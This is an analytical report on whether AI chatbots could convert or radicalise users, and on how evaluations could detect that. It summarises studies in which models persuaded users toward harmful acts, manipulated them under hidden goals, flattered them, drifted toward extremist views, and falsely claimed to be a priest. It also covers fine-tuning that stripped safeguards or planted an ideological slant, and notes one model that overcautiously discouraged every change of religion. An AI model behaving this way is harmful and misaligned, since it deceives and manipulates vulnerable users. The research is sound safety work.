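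In the "resonance" condition, the influencer reinforced a belief that already mattered to the character, such as the belief that time outdoors is good for people. In the "persuasion" condition, it promoted a belief the character cared little about. Control influencers discussed the same beliefs neutrally. Every five turns, the researchers asked the character how important the belief was to it, how it felt about supporters and opponents, how much money and time it would give, and whether it would join a violent protest or go to war for the belief.

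Both kinds of influence made the characters more extreme than the controls on all six measures, and reinforcement had the larger effect on each. Some of this gap existed when the conversation began, so only its later growth can be due to what the influencer wrote. Reinforcing one belief also strengthened a related one, while an unrelated belief changed much less. The results were similar with a second language model.

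If people respond the same way, a chatbot that agrees with its users could be more dangerous than one that argues with them. But Seckin and colleagues say their study is about the weaknesses of AI agents, not of people, and its design gives several reasons to take this caveat seriously. The characters had no money to give and no war to fight in, so extreme answers had no consequences for them. The researchers had also told the influencer that it would pay $10,000 a month for the belief and spend 80 hours a week on it, while the control influencer would give nothing. A character could therefore have become more "committed" just by echoing what it had read. Echoing can't easily explain why reinforcement did better than persuasion, though, because the influencer had the same instructions in both conditions.

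The choice of beliefs is a bigger problem for that comparison. In the persuasion condition, characters picked the belief they cared about least from a list of ten trivial ones, such as that mountains are more inspiring than beaches or that tea is more relaxing than coffee. A real recruiter offers a newcomer something that could matter a great deal, such as salvation or justice. The experiment may show only that it is easier to make someone fanatical about health or money than about a trivial preference.

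Neither condition required a character to give up a view it already held. At most, the resonance condition resembles conversion in the wider sense, in which someone comes to hold an existing belief more fervently.

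## Who sets the direction of change

Miss Lee knew what she wanted her converts to believe. When a chatbot helps change someone's view, it is often less clear who chose the new one. The user may already have been moving towards it, with the chatbot merely agreeing. The model may favour some views without anyone having intended it, or its owner may have told it which views to promote.

### Following the user

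A chatbot that praises whatever its user proposes will help one person convert to Islam and another leave it. The user sets the direction, but the chatbot's agreement may still speed up the change, much as reinforcement made the simulated characters in the study by Seckin and colleagues more extreme.

In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. According to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages in the preceding weeks with Sarai, a chatbot he had created on Replika, and Sarai had encouraged him. A user who designs his own companion probably also sets much of its direction. Sarai's encouragement may still have mattered, but we can't tell from this case what he would have done without it.

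In other cases the two sides dispute who was leading. The family of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in 2025, is suing Google. The New Republic's *How AI Chatbots Are Supercharging Digital Radicalization* recounts that he first used Google's chatbot, Gemini, for things like travel plans. The lawsuit alleges that Gemini later declared its love for him, convinced him that federal agents were watching him to suppress evidence of conscious AI, and sent him to Miami's airport to destroy a truck. Google said the conversations were part of a lengthy role-play. Gavalas helped write the story if that is true, but if his family is right, an ordinary assistant gave him a mission he had not asked for. Either way, his belief looks more like a delusion than a conversion, since it concerned a plot centred on him.

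### A slant nobody chose

In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) tested whether models encourage some changes of religion more than others. They told 20 models that the user had belonged to one religion all their life and now felt drawn to another, and asked what the models thought. The 14 affiliations, which included atheism and agnosticism, gave 182 possible moves and 3,640 replies in total. GPT-5.4 scored each reply from 1 (strongly discouraging the move) to 7 (strongly encouraging it). Six people also scored 28 of the replies, and their scores were mostly within a point of GPT-5.4's.

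For each religion, the study compares J, the average score of replies about joining it, with L, the average for leaving it. A model favours a religion if J is higher than L. Comparing the two scores separates favouring a religion from being agreeable in general. A model that scored 6 on every move would be very encouraging, but its J − L would be 0 for every religion.

All the models except Anthropic's encouraged the proposed moves on average, while Anthropic's tended to discourage them. All 20 models also favoured Catholicism and disfavoured the Jehovah's Witnesses. On average, they favoured the Bahá'í faith and Sikhism too, and disfavoured atheism and agnosticism.

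Some of the differences were large. The odds that a model would encourage someone to join were 67% lower for the Jehovah's Witnesses than for Catholicism, and the odds that it would encourage someone to leave were 58% higher. For example, if half of the replies encouraged joining the Catholics, about a quarter would encourage joining the Witnesses. For atheism, the odds of encouragement were 17% lower for joining and 103% higher for leaving than they were for Catholicism.

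Israelsen and colleagues found no model actively campaigning for religious change, but some replies came close. Grok 4.20, the most lopsided model, warned a Catholic drawn to Buddhism against "spiritual tourism" but told a Buddhist drawn to Catholicism that the feeling might be "what Christians call grace". DeepSeek v3.1 wrote as if it were a church member when answering an agnostic interested in the Latter-day Saints, and suggested that the Holy Spirit might be inviting the user. Claude Sonnet 4.6 told the same agnostic to talk to former members as well as devoted ones.

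A slant is not always a bias, since there can be good reason to warn people about a religion. Jehovah's Witnesses shun some people who leave, and a friend who knew this would probably mention it to anyone thinking of joining. The scores are also relative, because every move into one religion is a move out of another. Suppose a model scores 5 on every move except those into the Witnesses, which get 3. J − L is then −2 for the Witnesses and about +0.15 for each of the other 13 religions, so the model seems to favour those 13 slightly even though it only warned people about one.

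Most of the researchers work at Brigham Young University, which belongs to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, one of the religions tested. The church was not among the three most favoured or the three least favoured religions, so the main findings don't obviously serve its interests. A more important limit is that the study used single questions and did not measure whether the replies influenced anyone.

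Presumably nobody at these companies decided to favour Catholics. Israelsen and colleagues suspect that post-training is partly responsible, since the models differed too much for their original training data to be the only cause. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) show in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* how such a slant can arise by accident. They fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4.1 on small sets of harmless-looking answers. One set had 100 answers about music that favoured country over pop and hip-hop and never mentioned politics. After training on this set, the model's extremity score on questions designed to draw out hard-right views rose from 0.09 to 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1.

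A country radio station that trained its chatbot this way could unknowingly make it promote political causes, although most listeners would ask less leading questions. Another training set contained 50 pieces of sales advice and marketing copy for food supplements, with every claim backed by research. After that training, the model's score for pushing back against dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.59. Training for one purpose can therefore change both which views a model favours and how readily it accepts the user's views.

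One slightly favourable reply about Sikhism is unlikely to convert anyone. A slant would matter more to someone who is undecided and returns to the question for months. Which way it pushed them would depend on the chatbot they used. Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4, for example, strongly disfavoured Buddhism, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured it.

### Chatbots with a creed

A chatbot's owner can set its direction just by changing its system prompt. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt. The change redirected the chatbot for a very large number of people at once, but so clumsily that users noticed almost immediately.

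Other organisations are open about what their chatbots are for. Gab, a social network popular with the American far right, has one called Arya that promotes the company's political views. In 2024 Catholic Answers, an American group that defends Catholic teaching, launched a chatbot in the form of a priest, Father Justin. It told users it was a real priest, and within days the group changed the character to a layman. People who use chatbots like these generally know whose views they will hear. A general-purpose assistant with a hidden purpose is more worrying, because its users have no reason to discount what it tells them.

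The Lowy Institute reports that members of some extremist forums discuss how to get around the safeguards of mainstream AI tools and recommend less moderated ones. It warns that chatbots steeped in extremist narratives could adapt to each lonely person who talks to them. That is plausible, but the forum discussions show only that some extremists want to use AI, not that it has helped them recruit anyone.

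### The Attempt to Persuade Eval

Whether recruiters can use a mainstream model depends partly on whether it refuses to persuade people for them. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, built the Attempt to Persuade Eval to measure this, and *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) describes the first results. In the test, a model is told to persuade a simulated user, played by a second model, of a statement the user doubts. A third model then judges whether each message attempts persuasion, regardless of whether it works. In a sample of messages, this judge agreed with the majority of three human raters 84% of the time.

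The test has 600 statements in six categories, from harmless facts to conspiracy theories and clearly harmful acts such as torture or mass murder. Every model tried to persuade the user of the harmless statements, and most also tried with conspiracy theories and controversial opinions. The models differed much more on the clearly harmful acts. Kowal, Timm and colleagues repeated the test on newer models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (2026).

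| Model | Attempts on clearly harmful topics |
|---|---|
| **Tested in 2025** | |
| GPT-4o | About 60% |
| Claude 4 Opus | About 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | About 30–35% |
| o3, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 4 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 8B | Almost none |
| **Retest, February 2026** | |
| Gemini 3 Pro, low reasoning setting | About 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning setting | About 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | Near zero |
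| Claude Opus 4.5 | Near zero |

GPT-4o refused every direct request from users for help with the same harmful acts. Its developers had apparently trained it to refuse to help with a crime, but not to refuse to persuade someone else to commit one.

Progress since then has been uneven. In *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) report that after they told Google about their results, a newer version of Gemini 2.5 was more than 50 percentage points less willing to persuade people on extreme topics. Gemini 3 Pro then did much worse. The reasoning setting, which controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers, made no difference to GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5. The wording of the instructions explains only part of Gemini 3 Pro's result. When the researchers removed a line about a research study and another urging the model to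 persuade as if its life depended on it, Gemini 3 Pro still attempted persuasion 75% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model, did so markedly less often.

The near-zero results show that companies can train a model to refuse, but this training protects people less well against recruiters who use other models. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to remove its safeguards, it attempted persuasion on 93% to 100% of topics in each harmful subcategory. In a small student project, Begmuratov found that four models anyone can download promoted conspiracy theories 85% to 100% of the time.

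Refusals also do little to stop models from promoting lawful religions and ideologies. A model that won't recruit for a terrorist group may still write a moving case for a sect that takes its members' wages and discourages them from seeing their families. Developers could hardly prohibit this without also preventing the model from helping a Methodist write a sermon.

### Human and automated recruiters

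Miss Lee had to eat, sleep and pay rent, and she could befriend only a few people at a time, while a chatbot can talk to millions. Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, had 12 million monthly users in October 2026, and they spent an average of two hours a day on it, according to a court filing described in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). Those conversations still cost money to run, and the company went bankrupt that month because it earned less than it spent.

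Persistence is harder to compare. A chatbot doesn't get tired or discouraged, but unlike a human believer, it may lose track of its purpose. Kowal and colleagues found that models tried to persuade less often over ten turns, as conversations drifted off the subject or the model began to flatter the user. Reminding the model of its goal at intervals would presumably help.

A chatbot can give thousands of people the same doctrine, while human recruiters improvise, misremember and sometimes lose their faith. But the chatbot stays consistent only as long as its underlying model stays the same. Successive versions of Gemini Pro varied, with no clear trend, in how readily they tried to persuade people of harmful things. If a movement relied on another company's model, an update could suddenly change whether the chatbot promoted the movement's doctrine.

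Most people recruiters approach do not convert. Even among guests who had volunteered for the Unification Church's workshops, about nine in ten never joined. This severely limits human movements, because recruiters lose every evening they spend on someone who leaves. A chatbot's owner loses very little when a conversation fails to convert the user.

A chatbot that is unlikely to convert any one user could still convert many people in total. Suppose a human recruiter befriends 20 people a year and converts one in ten of them, or two people. A chatbot with 12 million users that converted one in 100,000 would convert 120, which is 60 times as many, despite being 10,000 times less effective with each person. Both rates are invented, and the chatbot's true rate could be zero.

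Wide reach also makes the recruiter easier to expose. If a chatbot preached openly to 12 million people, some of them would complain to journalists within hours, as happened with Grok. A subtler slant might escape notice for years, but it would probably convert fewer people. The recruiter could avoid this trade-off by promoting the creed only to users who seemed lonely or unsettled, which would be easier with detailed knowledge of them.

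### The sale of Character.AI

A company can sell a companion chatbot along with what its users have told it. Character.ai named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for its platform on 2 December 2026, at over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). That is less than $3 per monthly user, although running the service will cost much more. The buyer gets the brand, the apps, the AI models, and adult users' accounts and chat histories, but not the accounts of under-18s. A court still has to approve the deal, with hearings due on 7 and 8 December.

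The bidder was less than three weeks old. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that Character.AI tried to keep its backer secret until the judge required the company to reveal that it was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

Forty-two attorneys general had objected to the terms proposed in November. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the chats came from more than 21 million American accounts and included conversations about self-harm and suicidal thoughts, some of them with characters posing as therapists. Under those terms, the buyer would not have had to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or delete data on request, and could have resold the data. The company replies that it is not selling to a data buyer, and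 that the chats are being transferred so that people can keep using their accounts. Harrison Dupré adds that the court has appointed an independent privacy expert to review the proceedings.

Users had reason to expect their conversations to stay private. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes a therapist character that told a tester, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me."

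Nothing suggests that the buyer wants to convert anyone. But a sale like this could give a new owner a user's trust and a knowledge of their troubles, which human recruiters spend months acquiring. If the owner then changed the system prompt, the user would still see the same name and manner, and might not connect a new interest in religion or politics with the change of ownership. Tailoring arguments to the listener hardly helped in the persuasion trials, but none of those models had two years of conversations about the person's private life to draw on.

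## How evaluations could detect conversion risk

If a new owner used a companion chatbot to recruit users to a cause, existing tests probably wouldn't show whether it was converting anyone. They measure either small changes of opinion in real people or how a chatbot replies to invented users. A test for conversion would have to follow real people for months, and it would need a very large number of them because conversion through a chatbot is probably rare.

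### Google DeepMind's trials

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published nine manipulation experiments by Akbulut and colleagues on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. About a third read a set of cards, and the rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. Both the cards and the model favoured one side, and the model always had a hidden goal. With half of the people who talked to it, the model also had instructions to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. With the other half, it could choose its technique but had instructions not to deceive anyone or invent facts.

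The experiments covered public policy, investment and health. Participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100 before and after, then could act on it. In the policy experiments, for example, British participants could sign a petition and donate part of a £3 bonus to a campaign group. Those in the investment experiments could ask to see a financial adviser or stake a bonus on their strategy, and those in the health experiments could give up money for a trial of a food supplement. Akbulut and colleagues invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and debriefed all participants at the end.

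The table compares people who talked to the model with people who read the cards. A dash means there was no statistically significant difference.

| Outcome | Policy | Investment | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened their view | More often | More often, especially with manipulation instructions | Less often without manipulation instructions |
| Flipped to the other side | More often | More often | More often, but only with manipulation instructions |
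| Signed a petition or asked for advice | More often | – | – |
| Gave up or staked money | – | More often | – |

A person flips when they cross the middle of the scale in the direction the model or the cards favoured. A move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip, but a fall from 95 to 55 does not, although it is a much larger loss of conviction. This makes flips a poor measure of conversion, for which the second change probably matters more.

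The comparison with cards also makes it hard to tell how persuasive the model was. The cards were one-sided too, so the trials show only how talking to the model compared with one-sided reading. In the health experiments, the cards carried invented reviews and were unusually persuasive, which may be partly why the model did so badly there. Participants in India also responded differently from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so results from one country may be a poor guide to another.

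### Why counting manipulative techniques is not enough

Akbulut and colleagues also had a language model search the policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was told to use them, and in 8.8% when Gemini was given only a goal and no instruction to manipulate.

More manipulation did not reliably bring more success. The instructions more than tripled the share of manipulative replies in the policy experiments but made no significant difference to how many people changed their views, signed or donated. This may be because some techniques put people off. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in the model's direction, while maligning other groups and making people doubt their environment were associated with more change in belief.

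These are correlations, and Akbulut and colleagues did not correct them for multiple comparisons. A model might also use guilt only when someone is already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it worked well. But if the pattern holds, it matters for conversion, because a recruiter who wants to weaken a newcomer's outside ties would malign outsiders and make her doubt the people around her. An evaluation that adds all eight techniques into one score could miss a model that stopped using guilt but kept using these two techniques.

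### The ISD audit

*Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026) describes how the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism, tested ten chatbots on radicalisation. Two analysts posed as users who were merely curious, already radicalised, or ready to act, and raised antisemitic, misogynist and anti-migrant ideas. They held 18 conversations of up to ten exchanges with each chatbot, which produced about 1,800 replies in all. The analysts scored each reply from 1, for discouraging harm, to 5, for endorsing or helping with it. The table counts scores of 4 or more as high-risk.

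| System | Type | Average score | High-risk replies, out of about 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arya (Gab) | Fringe | 4.2 | 162 |
| Nomi | Companion | 2.2 | 22 |
| Replika | Companion | 2.2 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 | General | 1.9 | 14 |
| Llama (Meta AI) | General | 1.8 | 3 |
| Character.ai | Companion | 1.6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General | 1.4 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | General | 1.4 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | General | 1.3 | 2 |
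| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 1.1 | 0 |

Leaving out Arya, 54 replies were high-risk, or one in 30. Companions produced 33 of them, about 6% of the companions' replies, compared with 2% for the general-purpose systems. Dukić and colleagues conclude that companions are riskier, but they advise caution because they tested so few. The caution is justified, since Nomi alone accounts for 22 of the 33, and Gemini had more high-risk replies than Replika and Character.ai combined. The researchers had also set up the companion characters to be "edgy" and non-judgemental, which probably made high-risk replies more likely.

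The mainstream systems' average score rose from 1.6 in the first exchange to 2.1 in the tenth. Nomi's rose by 1.5 points. In one conversation about feminism, Nomi gradually gave way and eventually wrote, "I will no longer defend feminism," as quoted in Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop*. Claude's score did not rise, and Dukić and colleagues found it was the only system that consistently calmed conversations.

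The analysts may have exaggerated this contrast. They had a script, but they could write their own prompts to press a system that had already validated a harmful idea. If they did, systems that validated such ideas early faced harder questions afterwards than systems that didn't. Using the same fixed script for every system would remove this problem but would make the conversations less natural.

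The content of the high-risk replies is more informative about conversion than the scores. Just over half of them introduced or confirmed a conspiracy theory. In 54 replies, 45 of them from Arya, the chatbot pointed the user to a fringe group or encouraged them to form one. Mainstream systems sometimes did this too, for example by suggesting Men Going Their Own Way, an online movement of men who avoid relationships with women. Another 28 replies encouraged the user to withdraw from the group they resented or to build a parallel society.

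Nobody knows what such a man would do with the suggestion. Tech and Social Cohesion points out that ISD scored the replies and did not study changes in people. The analysts' own views presumably did not change.

### The Elevate benchmark

In November 2026, Mackenzie Rice of the Christchurch Call Foundation described its new benchmark, Elevate, in an interview with Jankowicz (2026), *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* The foundation grew out of the international response to the 2019 attack on two mosques in New Zealand. Elevate covers 11 chatbots and has two kinds of scenario. In exploration scenarios, the user looks for information, and the chatbot has to recognise when to hold back. In expression scenarios, the user brings a grievance, and the chatbot has to avoid making it more ideological.

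That requirement, which Rice calls avoiding ideological escalation, is the baseline of Elevate's criteria. A chatbot can fail it by endorsing what the user proposes or by introducing something the user had not raised. Counting the second kind of failure would be especially useful in a test for conversion, because it helps show whether the chatbot or the user set the direction.

In *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, Windeler and Rice based the opening messages of their test conversations on research into publicly available material. A panel that included people who work with those leaving violent extremism checked whether the messages were realistic, and a simulated user then talked to the chatbot. The research and the panel's check should make the simulated users more believable than characters a researcher made up, though an expert can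 confirm only that a message is plausible, not how its writer would react to the reply. Windeler and Rice planned to compare the verdicts of human and AI judges, with the experts as the standard.

A chatbot fails a scenario if most judges fail it. Rice told Jankowicz that they did not demand unanimity because people disagree about what counts as harm so early on the path to violence. People would disagree even more about conversion. If a chatbot encouraged a grieving atheist to pray, a panel of Baptists might pass it and a panel of humanists might fail it, so a majority vote would make the panel's religion the standard. Judges could agree more easily on narrower questions, such as whether the chatbot told the user to hide the prayers from her husband.

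Elevate is also about violence. A chatbot that drew people into a peaceful sect that took their wages might do well on it.

### What the three designs leave out

Google DeepMind's trials measured only one of the five markers of conversion, costly action, and the cost was at most a few pounds. Each participant rated one subject, so the trials couldn't measure breadth, and everything happened in one session. Participants answered questions about their trust in AI only at the end, so their answers can't show whether it had changed. The ISD audit and Elevate had no real users, so they can only record whether a chatbot encourages a marker, for example by recommending a new group of friends.

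None of the evaluation designs covers weeks of use, and some researchers deliberately remove the effects of earlier conversations. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), the model Kimi K2 played the user, and research assistants pasted its messages by hand into ChatGPT. They used temporary chats so that one conversation would not influence the next. This helps compare two models fairly, but it leaves out users who come back every night with memory switched on. The feedback model built from the logs of 19 users has the same limitation because it starts afresh with each conversation.

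Simulated users also have no family or friends to challenge a new belief. Google DeepMind's human participants did, but the researchers forbade them to leave the browser window so that they wouldn't discover that the charities did not exist. That rule also kept them from looking anything up.

Some evaluations test how chatbots respond to people in crisis, but they measure safety rather than conversion risk. *DistressBench* (2026) contains 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. The user writes once in 299 of them and three times in 416 of the remaining 419. Three messages are enough to show whether a chatbot mentions a crisis line, but too few to show whether it would spend a month linking a widow's relief from grief to a doctrine. *DistressBench* also reports that clinical safety labels for single turns were unreliable, which is a reason for judges of conversion risk to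 read whole conversations.

Existing evaluations hardly test public commitment. Google DeepMind's petition was anonymous, so nobody the participants knew would find out whether they had signed. Narrower tests each cover one other step in conversion. The benchmark by Singh and colleagues measures whether a chatbot encourages attachment, and the Attempt to Persuade Eval measures whether a chatbot will argue for a harmful view when asked.

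### How far simulated users can help

Testing models with simulated users costs little and puts no one at risk. For *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models and had an AI judge score them. The judge agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. This is decent evidence that the judge can recognise a behaviour, such as discouraging users from learning something for themselves, but it doesn't show how that behaviour affects people.

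Simulated users also change how the tested model behaves. Akbulut and colleagues generated artificial conversations alongside their real ones and found more manipulative techniques in the artificial ones, which they attributed to differences in how real and simulated participants interact. A developer who relied on those simulations would have overestimated how often the model manipulates real people.

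The more basic difficulty is that a language model playing a convert has no life for the conversion to change. Seckin and colleagues found that their simulated characters became more extreme, but left to future research whether such characters would keep their new positions under repeated questioning. Even if they did, the model might only be continuing to play its role.

Reiter (2025) argues in *I want a benchmark for emotional upset* that the only rigorous way to evaluate a real-world effect is to measure it directly, and that benchmarks can at best assess qualities that matter for it. That seems right for conversion, but simulations could still screen a model before release. A simulated user might return every day for three simulated months, with memory on, while judges counted how often the model discouraged her from seeing a friend, made comfort depend on a belief, or asked for a bigger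 sacrifice than the week before. A bad result would be a good reason to fix the model, but a good result would be less informative because the users who convert may be ones nobody thought to simulate.

### A study that could detect conversion

A better evaluation would enrol ordinary people who are about to start using a chatbot regularly, measure them before they begin, and follow them for a year. The early measurement matters because converts retell their past, which makes their later accounts of what they used to believe unreliable. Ideally the researchers would take two or three readings before the start, so that regression to the mean doesn't make the results hard to interpret, as it did in the Hong Kong study of moral judgements.

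They would then need a measure for each marker. These are suggestions, and each would need a trial run.

| Marker | What researchers could record |
|---|---|
| Breadth of belief change | Ratings of 20 or so beliefs each month, and the reasons people give for them |
| A changed account of oneself | A one-page life story, written at the start and again after six and twelve months |
| Persistence | The same measures six months after regular use has stopped |
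| Costly action | Money, time, jobs and relationships given up outside the study |
| Company and trust | The people each participant confides in, and how far they trust them and other sources |

The life stories may be the most useful item, and they cost almost nothing to collect. If a participant describes her twenties as happy in January and as years of blindness in December, researchers have her account from before her view changed, which studies of conversion have nearly always lacked. Raters could compare the two accounts without knowing which chatbot she had used.

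Ratings alone could miss a conversion. Suppose that in January a woman attributes her brother's drinking to his divorce, the layoffs at her firm to a bad manager, and her vote for higher taxes to the state of the local school. By December she attributes all three to people having turned away from God. Her support for higher taxes may be unchanged, but her network of beliefs, meaning which beliefs support which others, has changed. Researchers can map this network by asking whether she would change her mind about one thing if she turned out to be wrong about another. Twenty beliefs make 190 pairs, too many to ask about every month, but asking about a random 30 pairs each time would show whether one belief was coming to support the rest.

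Participants could also name a friend or relative whom the researchers may contact. A sister might notice that a participant has stopped coming to Sunday lunch. She may also dislike the new religion and describe it unfairly, so researchers should treat her account as evidence but not as conclusive. Records of participants' contact with other people can also reveal other possible causes of a conversion. If a man joined a climbing club in March, met a Buddhist there and converted in June, the chatbot may have played no part.

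Following people after they stop using the chatbot would show whether their new view lasts without it. But people who stop on their own may do so because they have lost interest in the belief, which would make the belief look more fragile than it is. Researchers could avoid this by paying a randomly chosen half of participants to stop for some months. They should exclude anyone who depends on the chatbot for support in a crisis.

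Finally, participants would agree in advance to share their chat logs. Logs collected from everyone, starting before anything went wrong, would supply the comparison group that the research on 19 users with delusions lacked. Researchers could also see whether the user or the chatbot first mentioned the creed. The study would still miss cases, because some people will write more guardedly if they know a researcher may read their chats, and some will delete the most revealing parts.

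### The arithmetic of a rare outcome

Nobody knows how often chatbots convert people, and court cases are a poor guide because someone who quietly joins a sect gives the police no reason to look at his phone. According to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, Jaswant Singh Chail's was the only confirmed case by December 2025 of a chatbot helping someone to radicalise himself towards political violence, although French courts were dealing with a similar one.

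A study that found nothing would be less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose researchers follow 10,000 users for a year and none of them converts. If every user had the same probability p of converting, the chance of seeing no converts at all would be (1 − p)^10,000. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with that result, they set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / 10,000

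A study that finds no cases among 10,000 people is still consistent with a rate of up to about 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 converts among a billion users. For any large group, the upper limit on the rate is about 3 divided by the number of people. About 6,700 of Google DeepMind's participants talked to the model, so even if the researchers had looked for converts among them and found none, the limit would have been 4.5 in 10,000.

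The study also needs a comparison group, because some users would convert even if chatbots had no effect. In the New Zealand earthquake survey, 5.3% of people outside the affected region took up a religious identity within two years. At that rate, 530 of 10,000 users would do so without any influence from chatbots. Most of them would show few of the five markers, but some might show all five and be mistaken for people whom a chatbot converted.

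The comparison is what makes it so large. If p₁ is the rate in one group and p₂ the rate in the other, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.85 reflects two conventional choices, a 5% risk of finding a difference that does not exist and an 80% chance of finding one that does. For a rise from 1 to 2 converts in 10,000, p₁ is 0.0001 and p₂ is 0.0002. The sum in the brackets is about 0.0003 and the squared difference is 0.00000001, so n is roughly 235,000 people per group. The result would depend on about 24 converts in one group and 47 in the other. If 40% of participants dropped out, as they did in New Zealand, the researchers would need to recruit about 390,000 per group.

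Measurement errors would be a bigger problem than dropouts. Suppose the questionnaires wrongly label one in every 1,000 non-converts as a convert. That adds 10 false cases per 10,000 people to the one or two real ones, so the researchers would have to distinguish 11 in 10,000 from 12, which would take about 1.8 million people per group. They could avoid this by interviewing everyone the questionnaires identify as a convert. With 235,000 people per group, that would mean about 540 interviews, a manageable number. The interviewers should not know which chatbot each person used.

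Another way to reduce the number of participants needed is to study people who are more likely to convert. If 1 in 100 recently bereaved or isolated users converted, about 2,300 users per group would be enough to detect a rise to 2 in 100. Both rates are hypothetical, and the results would apply only to similar users.

Large AI companies could easily find 470,000 people, which is less than one in a thousand of ChatGPT's weekly users. But a company has an interest in a study that finds nothing, so outside researchers should choose the measures, hold the data and publish the results whatever they are.

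### Ethics

Recruiting bereaved and isolated people would make the study much smaller, but they are also the people researchers have most reason to protect. Akbulut and colleagues thought it indefensible to cause participants real harm. They kept the stakes low, and a Google DeepMind review board chaired by independent academics supervised the work. The study ended with a video, an explanation and a compulsory quiz to make sure participants understood the deception. These safeguards are adequate when the deception concerns a fictitious charity. But if a study converts someone to faith in God, a debriefing after six months cannot undo it, and the person may well deny needing one.

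So researchers shouldn't test for conversion by giving people a chatbot with a creed. They could instead leave one group with the ordinary product and give another a version designed to carry less risk, such as one that asks more about the user's friends. Nobody would face more danger than they already do, and fewer conversions in the second group would still show that the chatbot's design matters. If the groups did not differ, the result would be ambiguous, because the design change might have been too small to have an effect.

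Informed consent is also difficult. Telling participants that a study is about conversion may put them on their guard, but they can't really agree to it if they don't know. A fair compromise might be to tell them that the study concerns how views on religion, morality and politics change while people use AI, and to list everything the researchers will read. The monthly questionnaires could still affect the result, since being asked about God regularly may lead someone to think about the subject more. Researchers could measure this effect by randomly assigning some participants to answer only the first and last questionnaires.

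The researchers also have to decide beforehand what they will do when they see a participant changing. If participants plan to hurt themselves or someone else, the researchers should intervene. If participants are giving their savings to a lawful church, it is much less clear that the researchers have any right to intervene, and doing so would also spoil the study. Festinger's observers ended up steering the group they had come to watch, which shows the risk of improvising.

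A user's consent to share their chatbot logs doesn't cover the other people they mention, such as husbands, patients and friends. Researchers would have to remove details about these people before anyone read the conversations, and store the logs where no company could sell them the way Character.AI is now trying to sell its users' chats. Participants should be able to withdraw their logs at any time, even if they have converted and their logs are the ones the study most needs.

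## Safeguards and their costs

Developers have to decide how their chatbots should behave well before any year-long study of conversion is finished. They can aim safeguards at what seems to convert people, such as bonds and commitment, but researchers have rarely tested whether these safeguards change what users believe or do. Most of these safeguards would also hinder some people who have good reasons to change their minds.

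### Accuracy and flattery

The best-tested safeguard is an instruction to use only accurate arguments. Costello and colleagues found that when GPT-4o argued for a conspiracy theory, this instruction cut the resulting rise in belief by about two-thirds and reduced the share of its checkable claims that were clearly false from 23% to 6%. With the instruction, GPT-4o remained about as good at talking people out of conspiracy theories.

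Instructing a chatbot to make only accurate claims would do less to prevent conversion than to prevent misinformation, because nobody can fact-check much of what a convert comes to believe, such as that God spoke to a prophet or that loyalty matters more than freedom. The rule would also have to cover omissions. Otherwise, a chatbot promoting a strict sect could describe its friendly meals and never mention what happens to people who leave. Warning labels seem a poor substitute, since telling people that a writing assistant was biased did not stop it from changing their opinions.

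Some evidence also supports reducing sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) had people discuss a real quarrel from their lives with a chatbot that either flattered them or didn't. The flattered group became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated the chatbot's answers more highly and were more willing to use it again, which gives companies a commercial reason to keep some flattery. Each person discussed only one quarrel, so the experiment doesn't show that a less flattering chatbot would convert fewer people.

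Developers can also overcorrect. If a Muslim tells a chatbot that she is drawn to Christianity, a model trained to push back may defend Islam only because she already believes in it. In the study of faith guidance, Anthropic's models tended to discourage every change of religion, which may be a mild form of this overcorrection.

### Outside ties and claims of affection

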